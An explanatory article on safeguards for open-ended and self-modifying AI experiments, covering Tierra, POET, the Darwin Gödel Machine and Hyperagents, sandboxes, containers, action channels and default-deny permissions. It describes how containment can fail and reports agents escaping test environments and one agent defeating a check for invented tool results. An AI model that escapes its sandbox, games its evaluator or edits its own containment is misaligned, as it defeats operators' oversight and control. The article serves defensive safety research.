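# Containment and monitoring protocols for evolutionary and open-ended AI experiments

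## What open-ended experiments do, and why they need their own safeguards

Open-ended search is a kind of computer experiment that keeps producing new and different things, such as programs, simulated creatures, obstacle courses or AI agents, instead of converging on one stated goal. It began in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software, and was modeled on biological evolution, which has produced new forms for billions of years. Machine-learning researchers later took it up, hoping to find training problems and designs that no person had thought of. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts it with directed search, the usual method of machine learning, in which a researcher writes a formula for the desired outcome and an algorithm adjusts parameters to meet it.

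An engineer containing a known product can start by listing what it might do. Nobody can make that list at the start of an open-ended experiment, because the products do not exist yet and the experimenter is hoping for surprises. The proposed safeguards therefore apply to the process, at particular points.

### One cycle of a run

A run is one execution of a search, from its start until it ends or someone stops it. Most runs repeat one short cycle. The search picks a parent from the archive, the stored set of past candidates, and makes an altered copy of that parent. A candidate is any agent, program or environment that the search has generated. An evaluator (a test, a program or another model) scores the copy. An acceptance gate, the rule for admission, then adds the copy to the archive or discards it. Each candidate has a lineage, the chain of parents that leads back to the start of the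 run.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a recent example from Meta. Its candidates are Python programs that call a language model. One part of each program solves tasks, and another part rewrites programs, including its own code. The run starts from a single program with a command shell and a file editor. In each cycle, the rewriting part receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations, the number of cycles left, and an instruction to modify any part of that code. Evaluation happens in stages to save computation. In the coding experiments, each new candidate first attempts 10 tasks, and only those that do well enough attempt 50 more.

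The search does not simply take the best candidate as the next parent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives the exact rule for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent on which *Hyperagents* builds. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s-0.5))}{1+c}$$

where $s$ is its score, $c$ the number of children it already has, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. A candidate that scores 0.5 and has three children gets a weight of 0.125. One that scores only 0.3 and has no children gets 0.119, almost the same. Weak and old candidates stay in play, so a flaw that entered the archive early can return as a parent late in the run.

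Dropping the archive would make a run easier to supervise, but much of what makes these systems work depends on it. Zhang and colleagues removed it for scientific reasons, letting each new candidate replace its predecessor. On a task of predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, the median test score over five runs was 0.0 without the archive, though with a wide interval (0.0 to 0.560), compared with 0.710 with it.

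Other systems change the cycle in ways that affect supervision. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a group of parents shares its experience and jointly produces a group of offspring, which makes it harder to trace a trait to one ancestor. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents write mathematical proofs that a program checks, and an accepted candidate can become a parent immediately, within the same generation.

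### Survival, paired worlds and written variations

Digital evolution is the oldest form. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991. Its self-copying programs share one computer memory and are selected only by whether they survive and replicate. Ray wrote the first replicator by hand, and evolution then produced parasites, and later parasites of the parasites. The steps of the cycle are not separate in Tierra, because a program that keeps copying itself has in effect passed its evaluation and become a parent. This leaves no point between the steps at which an experimenter could place a check.

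*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) applies this form to language models and warns that evolving systems have consequences "far less foreseeable than those of a designed AI under control". But its evidence comes from small models, and the one real large language model in its tests could not pass on its full competence within the budget. The paper also suggests that large models may not evolve this way, because copying them by teaching takes a lot of resources and loses much of what they know. A model that copies its own weights, by contrast, benefits from copying exactly and can set its mutation rate to zero, which stops evolution.

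Other systems generate agents and environments together. The standard example is *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that steers a two-legged walker across it. The list begins with flat ground and an untrained network. POET periodically alters some of the courses at random, changing the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the stairs or the roughness of the ground. It trains each network on its own course, occasionally tests it on the others, and replaces a course's network if another does better there.

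A course can produce new courses only once its walker scores at least 200 on it (scoring 230 and reaching the far end counts as solving it). A new course is eligible for the list only if its starting walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that look hopeless or trivial. More novel courses get priority, and when the list is full, the oldest drop out.

This produced skills that direct training did not. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had made and solved, and trained new networks on each one five times with the same optimiser. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The networks had learned to walk up to a hard obstacle and stand still, because the penalty was 100 points for falling and almost nothing for standing.

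Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, count POET as open-ended but say it must level off once its agents can cross every terrain the settings allow. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up to POET, explicitly aimed for unbounded invention.

In a third family, a language model writes the variations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach from Evolution through Large Models, which used a model trained on code to generate mutations. It then describes systems in which a model also judges which new tasks are interesting, and finally agents that modify themselves. Hughes and colleagues explain that a model trained on human writing is attractive because it makes changes that are meaningful to people and can help with selection as well as variation.

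The difference matters a great deal for containment. POET changes a stump's height in steps of 0.2, up to a maximum of 5, so a researcher could in principle survey the range of its courses before the run begins. Nobody could survey the range of Python programs that *Hyperagents* might produce, because it allows any edit to a program with shell access.

### Fixed scores and the ground in between

A search can use evolution without being open-ended. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) deals mostly with the ordinary case, in which a fixed score decides which candidates reproduce. With such a score, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every mess it removes may learn to make messes, and a robot that earns points for reaching the far side of a room may break a vase on the way because its score doesn't penalize breaking vases. But the experimenter at least knows what the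 score rewards and can look for problems that reward might cause. Lehman adds that most such experiments run in bare simulated worlds with nothing to damage.

Many current systems lie between the two. *Hyperagents* keeps a growing archive, as an open-ended search does, but its tasks and evaluators are fixed, its underlying language models are frozen, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents is hand-written. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* ranks parents by performance and novelty together. The Lean proof agents are closer to open-ended because their benchmark changes along with them, though a fixed set of 244 problems is kept outside the process for comparison.

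Removing limits does not guarantee novelty either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, replacing the visitors with vision-language models. In preliminary trials where the agents could publish freely, they published minor variations of the same image in quick succession, even after a warning. Open-endedness is still partly an ambition, so Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as one end of a continuum. They expect systems partway along it to pose several of the same risks in weaker form.

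### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Outputs are novel if an observer who has stopped learning will always find some later output harder to predict. They are learnable if an observer who has seen more of the system's history predicts them better.

Their illustration is a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and learns from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which may find them new but cannot learn from them, or for an alien with vastly greater knowledge, who understands them and is not surprised. Television static is not open-ended because a viewer who has grasped that it is random has nothing left to learn. Constantly switching between unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because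 past channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

Sheth and colleagues put this into formulas. Let $A_t$ be the thing produced at time $t$, let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive state after seeing everything up to $t$, and let $\mathcal{L}(M_t, A)$ be the error when the observer predicts $A$ from that state. Write $e(s,u) = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(M_s, A_u)]$ for the error, averaged over chance, of an observer who stopped watching at time $s$ and predicts the product of time $u$. The system shows novelty if, for every time $t$ and every later time $t'$, some still later time $t^*$ gives

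$$e(t,t^*) > e(t,t')$$

In words: freeze the observer at time $t$ and pick any later product, and there will be a still later one that this observer predicts worse. The system is learnable if, for any three times in the order $t$, $t'$, $t^*$,

$$e(t',t^*) < e(t,t^*)$$

That is, an observer who watches until $t'$ predicts any given later product better than one who stopped at $t$.

A safety test written before the run and never revised is like the frozen observer. The novelty condition guarantees that, for any earlier candidate, the test will meet a later one it predicts less well. The condition doesn't specify how much worse the prediction will be, and it doesn't measure harm, since a candidate can be both surprising and safe. Sheth and colleagues define risk separately, as the harm an observer expects from a product given what the observer knows. Safety certification fails when one product's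 risk falls below the acceptable threshold and a later product's risk exceeds it. They concede that the parallel condition on human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. The definition of open-endedness therefore explains why a one-time test may stop being informative, but it doesn't show that danger must grow.

The learnability condition is more favorable to oversight. A monitor that keeps learning has an advantage over one that stopped, but the formula doesn't guarantee that its predictions are good enough. In their discussion of safety, Hughes and colleagues point out that if the products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for people and loses the property that made it useful.

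Real observers also watch for only a limited time, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

### Setting incentives instead of a target

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of purpose in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which tacitly includes doing no harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn.

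Their worked example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which specifies neither intelligence nor benefit. The humans it produced do not pursue survival and reproduction as such. They have hunger and sexual desire, which led to survival and children in the environments where humans evolved. That connection breaks when the environment changes. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

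In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will produce creative results. POET's band of 50 to 300, for example, specifies no gait or type of obstacle, but it helped determine which obstacles the walkers learned to cross. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and has to wait to see what products result.

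This gives the designer less control in two ways. First, the designer has no description of the intended product to check the result against. Second, when the result is wrong, it is unclear which rule to change, because a small change in the starting conditions passes through many generations before it shows in the result, and along the way candidates also alter the conditions for one another.

It is still unclear how far this loss of control goes, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations. Breeders have produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of evolution afterwards. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, devastated the local ecology without controlling it. The breeders could inspect each generation before choosing parents, while nobody could do this with the toads after their release. For software,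 Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring predictability directly by forking a run into several copies with different random seeds and seeing how far the copies diverge.

They also resist concluding that agents should always follow the incentives of the search. Evolution rewards reproduction, but much of what people value, such as justice or intellectual work, comes from humans caring about more than that. This is a fair objection to any safeguard that only enforces the explicit incentive. However, human evolution is a single case, and the people who judge its outcome to be good may be biased because they are products of it.

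### Clune's argument about risk

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes the most extreme case of the loss of control. An AI-generating algorithm, as Clune defines it, would learn its own network designs, learning rules and training environments until it produced general AI. He contrasts this with the "manual" path, on which researchers invent the components one by one and then combine them. An AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended, since it could stop on reaching a target such as passing the Turing test, and it need not use evolution. His argument therefore concerns a related class of systems that overlaps heavily with evolutionary and open-ended ones.

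Clune thinks the automated path is more dangerous because it sets out to create a runaway process, which might also take off suddenly. Its designers would have less influence over the values of the resulting AI. A researcher who copied the harsh competition of natural evolution might get an AI skilled at violence or deception, because those traits won in the simulated world. Some organisations would have a motive to use such competition anyway if it were faster, or if people believed it was. The resulting AI would probably also be harder to understand than one people had built themselves, though Clune acknowledges that present neural networks are already so opaque that the difference may not matter.

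He published anyway because he believes that technology on balance does more good than harm, though he allows that this one could be the exception. He also thinks society can prepare better for a path it knows about. If this is the fastest path to general AI, he finds it hard to imagine that nobody will take it. He reports that very intelligent people disagreed with him about publishing.

These reasons support disclosure better than they support the essay's request that the field move a substantial part of its research investment onto the more dangerous path. That request also depends on Clune's judgement that the benefits of reaching general AI sooner outweigh the added risk, which he states without much argument. His case for the danger rests on analogy and the logic of incentives, with no experiment to support it, but he does work in the field and co-wrote the POET paper, *Open Questions*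 and *Hyperagents*.

### Where the safeguards act

A sandbox, an isolated environment such as a simulated world, a virtual machine or a container, surrounds the steps at which candidates run. These are evaluation and, in self-rewriting systems, variation. Zhang and colleagues report using sandboxing and human oversight in their experiments. Limits on action channels, the routes by which a candidate can affect or learn about something outside, apply at the sandbox's edge, and limits on computing resources and copying apply wherever candidates run or multiply. Human approval of generated tasks, the problems that the search writes for agents to learn in, belongs at the acceptance gate, and it must come before admission if an accepted candidate can become a parent at once. Monitoring covers the scores, logs and lineages that each cycle produces, and a tripwire triggers an alarm or a stop when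 one of those readings meets a condition fixed in advance. Halting criteria, the stated rules for pausing, ending or rolling back a run, determine whether another cycle begins. Sheth and colleagues, who hold that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximized at once, also propose a budget for how far successive products may differ, which would apply at the variation step. The choice of parents then multiplies whatever has passed these checks, including any candidate that exploited a gap in one of them.

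## Sandboxed simulation

"Sandbox" can refer to two barriers that people often confuse. One is a simulated world, where an agent's actions have only simulated effects. For example, a POET walker controls a body that exists only inside a physics program, so a fall damages no equipment. The other is an isolated computer, where code that a candidate writes actually runs and can delete files. The isolation should keep that code from reaching the host (the computer underneath) and anything connected to it.

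A POET walker has no command for opening a file or sending a message, so it could affect the host only if its movements happened to trigger a bug in the simulator. A coding agent has commands for both, and whether it can use them to reach anything important depends on how the operator has set up the machine.

Some experiments use both a simulator and a sandbox. In the robotics part of *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues had each candidate write a reward function, code that scores a robot's behavior during training. A four-legged robot then learned from those scores in a physics simulator. The candidate's code itself was not simulated and ran on an isolated computer.

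### Tierra's imaginary computer

Thomas Ray's first plan for Tierra relied on physical isolation. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray wanted to run its self-copying programs directly in the memory of an ordinary personal computer. He would have kept that computer separate from all others, labeled it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port.

Physical barriers such as metal bars do not rule out carelessness or sabotage. Levy compares a possible escape to the Internet Worm of November 1988, when a program released by a student copied itself across the network. He thinks evolving programs could be worse because selection would favor the ones that were hardest to remove. Ray visited the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer at Los Alamos, and they suggested that he invent a computer and simulate it inside a real one.

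Ray took the advice to run his evolving programs on an imaginary computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) says the most urgent reason for doing so is the danger that programs written in real machine code might evolve into viruses or worms with changing "genotypes". He argues that a program written for an imaginary computer is only data on a real one, and no more threatening than a word processor's text file.

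Tierra's machine language has 32 instructions, each five bits long, and no physical processor uses it. The Tierra program reads an organism's next instruction, looks up its meaning and changes a simulated memory accordingly. That memory, which Ray calls the soup, is usually a block of 60,000 bytes. Each organism has its own simulated processor and may write only to the part of the soup that Tierra has assigned to it. If somebody copied an organism onto another computer, that computer could not run it.

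This barrier is very useful for open-ended experiments because it doesn't depend on predicting what will evolve. Ray wrote his first replicator, 80 instructions long, only to test the simulator, and he expected to spend years getting evolution to work. Parasites of only 45 instructions appeared within the first run and copied themselves using the code of longer organisms. Some hosts then evolved a way to hide, and new parasites evolved a way around it. Levy reports that Ray's collection later exceeded 29,000 genotypes. Tierra interpreted all of them in the same way, so Ray did not have to recognize a parasite to contain it.

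Ray gave up almost nothing by using this barrier, because the imaginary computer was also better for evolution. Real machine languages are "brittle", meaning that nearly any random change breaks the program. Part of the problem is their size. Ray estimates that one language with only ten operations has about $10^{11}$ instructions once the numbers attached to each operation are counted as part of it. He left such numbers out of Tierra's language, so an organism finds another piece of code by searching for a matching pattern, much as one molecule binds to another, instead of using an exact address. Ray even suggests that brittleness may make the security argument moot, since programs in real machine code might hardly evolve at all. Language models have since removed much of that protection, because they can rewrite ordinary code without breaking it.

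Ray later planned to let organisms move between computers. *Containment* (Ray, 1995), part of his proposal for a network version of Tierra, describes a virtual network laid over the real one. When an organism executed an instruction to communicate, the Tierra software would interpret it and pass the data only to another Tierra installation. The software itself would not evolve. Ray compares it to a mail program, which carries messages from people no one controls, some of them malicious, without causing trouble because the messages are only data.

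The comparison is weaker than it looks, because data is harmless only if the program that reads it is free of flaws that let the data run as commands. The 1988 worm spread partly through such a flaw, a debugging feature in the widely used mail program sendmail. Ray (1996) nevertheless writes that the virtual system "provides absolute security". His argument shows that Tierran organisms cannot run directly on an ordinary computer, which is a strong protection. But it assumes that the Tierra software itself is sound, which is presumably why Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the network project. Ray used Tierra's barrier in published experiments and defended it by its design, but he gives no measurements of how well it resists attempts to break it.

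### Virtual machines and containers

Coding agents have to run ordinary software, so experiments with them cannot use a language that works only inside the experiment. These experiments need an isolated computer instead, and there are two common ways to make one.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own virtual disk, memory and network card. A program called a hypervisor creates it and gives it a share of the host computer's hardware. An ordinary operating system runs inside it as it would on a physical computer. Unlike Tierra's imaginary computer, a virtual machine usually imitates the same type of processor as the host's and runs most instructions directly on the host's processor, so code that escaped would still work. To escape, the code would normally have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or one of the virtual devices, or use a connection that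 the operator had left open.

A container is lighter than a virtual machine because it doesn't have its own operating system kernel, the core program that controls files, memory and hardware. Its programs run on the host's kernel, which gives them a private view of the file system, running programs and network, and can limit their memory and processor time. Docker is a popular tool for making containers. Containers start quickly and use little memory, which suits a search that has to run many candidates. However, a flaw in the shared kernel may expose the host and every other container on it. Operators who want more protection can put the containers inside a virtual machine.

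Both methods normally provide a working network connection unless the operator removes it, and both expose any folder or password that the operator chooses to share. Careless configuration can therefore undermine containment even when the isolation method itself is secure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents under test had reached real organizations' systems from environments that should have contained them, although these were cybersecurity evaluations, not open-ended searches.

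### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented open-ended search on isolated computers is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change first and then tests whether it helped.

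As in *Hyperagents*, a run starts with one simple Python agent built around an unchanging language model. In each of 80 iterations, a fixed procedure examines the logs of the chosen parent's earlier attempts at programming tasks and proposes one general improvement, written as a request a programmer might receive. The parent then carries out the request on its own code to produce a new candidate.

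The loose acceptance gate admits a candidate to the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the lineage of the best final agent includes two candidates, from iterations 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents. A stricter gate might have discarded both. Because the loose gate also admits defective candidates, the sandbox has to contain them as well as good ones.

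The team used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes pass the relevant tests. The team used a version from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages, and the team chose it partly because language models were less likely to have seen it in training. Evaluation began with the same stages of 10 and 50 tasks as in *Hyperagents*. On SWE-bench, a candidate that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two was tested on another 140.

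Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. The full benchmark gives the better estimate. The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% suggests that some of the apparent gain came from selecting an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

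The improvements were ordinary programming work. The original editor could only overwrite a whole file, while the improved one could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose among the results. Gains leveled off early when the team let only the original agent make changes. When the team removed the archive, the agents made very little progress on SWE-bench.

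A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and no person approved the changes during that time. Zhang and colleagues say that the system evaluated proposed modifications "without any human intervention", though they also list human oversight among their precautions. These statements are compatible if oversight meant watching the scores and code changes, which the team says it did. But this kind of oversight leaves the sandbox as the host's main protection when a new candidate first runs.

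### The safeguards in two experiments

*Hyperagents*, the 2026 successor, lets candidates rewrite more of the procedure that produces changes. Its safeguards are similar, but the paper describes them in more detail.

| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | *Hyperagents* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes for running and modifying agents; agents cannot modify the host | Docker containers with a restricted workspace |
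| Network access | Limited | No general access to outside networks; a mirror supplies common software packages |
| Time and memory limits | Strict time limit on each execution, plus resource limits | Timeouts, memory limits and computing limits |
| Hidden test tasks | Agents do not see the official tests while solving a task, but the SWE-bench procedure that proposes improvements does | Separate test tasks, which candidates never see, for the final evaluation only |
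| Logs | Full lineage of code changes and evaluations, which allows rollback | Prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and results, all released publicly |

Hiding tests from an agent does not always hide them from the search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improvement procedure received SWE-bench's official tests together with the agent's failed solution. It was told to propose general improvements and avoid fixes for a particular problem, but information from the tests could still influence the next agent's code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues reserved separate tasks for the end, which they say prevents direct leakage but doesn't stop candidates from exploiting weaknesses in the training tasks.

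Zhang and colleagues claim that isolating the Darwin Gödel Machine limits what its agents can do to the host, and that time limits reduce the risk of runaway execution. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. They say they are confident that the work "was never unsafe" because it was sandboxed and the models available at the time had limited ability, but that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. Only the sandboxing carries over to an experiment with a stronger model. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with o3-mini solving the Polyglot tasks.

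*Hyperagents* claims that the measures should prevent unintended side effects, contain failures and keep changes within the experiment. The paper concedes that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems become more capable. It does not say at what level of capability this would happen or give a way to test for it.

Both teams used their sandboxes in published experiments, but neither team's safety discussion includes a measured test of the barrier, such as how often a capable agent escapes when instructed to try. The absence of harmful behavior is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about the candidates than about the sandboxes, because the candidates were scored on solving tasks inside and may never have had a reason to try to escape.

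The limits on what candidates can edit may also loosen. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and the other fixed parts of *Hyperagents* out of the candidates' reach, partly for safety. But they also describe this restriction as a limit on self-improvement, and propose that future work extend what candidates can edit to the evaluation procedure, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. This proposal conflicts directly with the main safeguard, because the execution environment includes the container, and a system that could modify it could modify its own sandbox.

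### What has to cross the wall

A perfectly sealed sandbox would be useless for a search, because each cycle has to take in tasks and old logs and send out new code, answers and scores. Each of these transfers is a possible route for influence, even if the candidate never accesses the host.

The evaluator is the hardest component to sandbox. If it runs in the same container as the candidate, the candidate's code may be able to alter it, but even an evaluator outside the container has to read what the candidate produced. Placing the evaluator out of reach, as in *Hyperagents*, stops a candidate from rewriting its own score but not from earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, one agent defeated a check for invented tool results without leaving its sandbox.

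Calls to the language model also cross the sandbox boundary. Both systems use closed models that run on their providers' computers, so each call sends a candidate's text out of the experiment and brings a reply back. This is probably why the *Hyperagents* paper says "no general external network access" rather than "no network access". The package mirror is a similar exception. It lets candidates install ordinary software without browsing the internet, but the software comes from outside.

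Finally, a sandbox can't protect people once researchers take the results out and use them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results transfer well. Its best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original. This is good evidence that the search found generally useful code, but it also means that anything harmful in that code could carry over to another model or task. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by not deploying the agents in real development environments and by planning to leave out of the public release any components that grant elevated system access.

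### Realism and the gap between simulation and reality

An experimenter can usually make a simulation teach more by making it more realistic, but then whatever the agents learn, including anything dangerous, is also more likely to work in the real world. Nothing outside Tierra runs its organisms' language, so they are both harmless and useless on a real computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned on real software projects with a real command shell, so their skills work elsewhere.

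Behavior that was safe in a simulation, even a realistic one, may fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this problem. They reason that running such a search in the physical world costs too much, so agents meant for use there will have to learn in simulation first. Every simulation leaves something out or gets something wrong, so an agent can come to rely on an error or meet a situation that the simulation never contained.

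A simulated score can leave physical safety untested, as in the robotics experiment in *Hyperagents*. Candidates had practiced writing reward functions for walking forward, and were then tested on writing one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The best candidates' rewards almost always produced jumping, which scored better than standing tall. This counts as success in the simulator, but it is little evidence that a physical robot could land repeatedly without damaging itself or hitting someone.

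Testing on real robots would answer such questions, but open-ended search makes it unusually difficult. A researcher normally needs a robot, a simulation of it and a physical copy of the simulated environment. Many artificial-life worlds contain large numbers of interacting agents, which would require many robots. POET also generates its environments, so someone would have to build each new obstacle course by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that researchers develop and publish a standard procedure for moving from simulation to physical robots, one that combines common robots and building parts with a working open-ended search.

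They also propose using a second simulator as a less expensive substitute for reality. The search would train its agents in a fast, less accurate simulator and then test them in an independent, more detailed one. For POET, the simple version is to change some physical constants of the obstacle course. A more ambitious version is to rebuild the course in a different, more realistic physics engine. A researcher could then take the walkers that solve their own courses, run them in the second simulator and count how many still reach the end. Those that fail have probably learned something that depends on the first simulator's physics.

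The proposal would make research faster and avoid broken robots, but Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a second simulator does not fully represent the real world. Failure in the second simulator is a useful warning, but success is weaker evidence because both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as worn joints or a person walking across the course. If the search uses the second simulator's results to choose parents or lets agents adapt to it, as the proposal allows, later candidates will fit its errors too, and it will no longer be an independent test. The experimenter would then need to keep a third set of conditions aside, much as *Hyperagents* keeps its test tasks aside. Ecoffet and colleagues offer the two-simulator method as a research project and report no experiment with it.

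Even with a good stand-in, moving evaluation to real equipment introduces new risks. A search can safely try a controller that crashes in simulation, but trying it on a physical robot may cause damage. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask whether a search can find good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and how much effort that would take for a given level of confidence. One benchmark they suggest is to find as many different robot controllers as possible without testing any that hit a wall. A harder one gives the search a list of categories in which it should find excellent solutions and a list of categories in which it must never find any. The search might use similarities between categories to avoid the forbidden ones. Both benchmarks are still proposals, and both could run entirely in simulation, where failing to avoid a bad candidate does no damage.

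## Limits on actions, resources and copying

Some things have to pass in or out of the sandbox, so the operator has to decide how narrow to make each action channel. A narrower channel usually hinders the search somewhat.

### The channels of a typical run

The narrowest useful setting for incoming data is a fixed set of read-only files that the operator copies into the sandbox before the run. Nothing on the internet can then reach a candidate through this channel, including text written to mislead a language model. The search cannot use anything the operator did not think to include. That loss may be small when a language model writes the variations, because the model already has broad general knowledge from its training. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model invents training tasks for a simulated robot, and each run starts from only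 three task descriptions.

Calls to a language model are harder to restrict because they often go to an outside provider. The operator can place a small relay program between the candidates and the provider. The relay holds the password, passes text to one named model and limits the number of calls. It should also switch off features such as web search, which would give a candidate the internet access that the sandbox blocks. These limits prevent the search from trying a different model or using extra calls on a promising candidate.

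The main choice of tools is between a command shell, which can run any installed program, and a short list of functions with fixed inputs, such as "start the simulator". The short list is much easier to check. But some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from agents rewriting their own file editor, which a fixed list of tools would have prevented.

A candidate also needs somewhere to write files. A temporary folder is enough if the operator's software erases it after each evaluation, so that one candidate cannot leave files for another. Erasing the folder also destroys notes that might have helped later candidates, so anything worth inheriting has to go through the archive, where the acceptance gate can check it.

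Limits on computing time, memory and simultaneous processes protect the host and control the cost of a run. They are hard to set because an open-ended search may produce useful results only late in a run. Sheth and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which evolves programs with a language model. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins, and with a limit of half a million it would probably have missed the rule. Sheth and colleagues conclude that resource limits should adapt during a run. An adaptive limit might give more computing time to candidates that make progress, but it would also give more to candidates that exploit flaws in the evaluator.

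The safest way to get results out is one-way export. Software inside the sandbox puts a result in an outgoing folder, software outside collects it, and nothing comes back, not even a confirmation. Some industrial sites enforce this with a data diode, hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. A candidate cannot use such a channel to exchange messages with anything outside or to receive feedback on the effect of its output. The search uses scores to choose parents, so the evaluator has to be on the inner side of the one-way exit, in a compartment that candidates cannot write to.

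The operator can also restrict what is exported. A single performance score is about as narrow as an export can be, but researchers can't learn from it how the candidate achieved its result. They usually want the code itself, and one-way export does not make that code safe to run elsewhere.

### Default-deny permissions

An operator can write permissions as default-allow, where a candidate can do anything except what is on a list of forbidden actions, or as default-deny, where it can do only what is on a list of permitted ones. Default-allow works only if somebody has thought of every harmful action, which nobody can do for an open-ended search. Default-deny only requires the operator to know what the run needs.

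Different parts of a run need different permissions, so each part should have its own list. The permissions below would suit an imaginary run, similar to OMNI-EPIC, in which a program uses a language model to write obstacle courses and a simulated robot learns to cross them. The numbers are only examples.

| Channel | Program that writes courses | Generated course | Robot's neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
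| Data in | Past courses from the archive, read-only | Its own code, read-only | Simulated camera images and joint positions |
| Language model | One model, 20 calls per course | None | None |
| Tools | None | One physics simulator | Six movement commands |
| Files | One new course file per cycle | Temporary folder, erased after use | None |
| Computing time | 10 minutes per course | 2 hours on one processor | A share of the same 2 hours |
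| Starting new copies | No | No | No |
| Results out | Course file, to the acceptance gate | Record of the simulation, to the evaluator | Movements, to the simulator |

Suppose the language model writes a course with a river, and the course's code tries to download a package that simulates water. The download fails because nothing in the table permits it, and the search moves on to another course. The operator later sees the refused request in the log and can decide whether to install the package before the next run. The search temporarily loses an idea, but the operator did not have to foresee that a course might need to simulate water.

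The generated course needs the most attention because it is a Python program, which can open files and network connections unless something stops it. The robot's neural network can only choose among six movements. Searching the course's code for forbidden commands would again allow everything not explicitly forbidden. The operating system or the container has to enforce the list of permitted actions from outside the program.

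*Hyperagents*, a published experiment, partly applies default-deny by blocking general network access but providing a mirror for packages. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes broader limits for AI agents that can change themselves. Such agents would not be allowed to acquire cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant of an agent would carry a digital signature that people could revoke. The letter reports no experiment with these limits. An operator could combine the signatures with default-deny by refusing to start any variant without a valid one.

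### What a narrow channel costs

OMNI-EPIC shows how much a search can do with a fairly limited set of actions. A language model describes a task in words, and the system turns this description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code does not compile, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times. Faldor and colleagues limited the system to writing code for one physics simulator, PyBullet.

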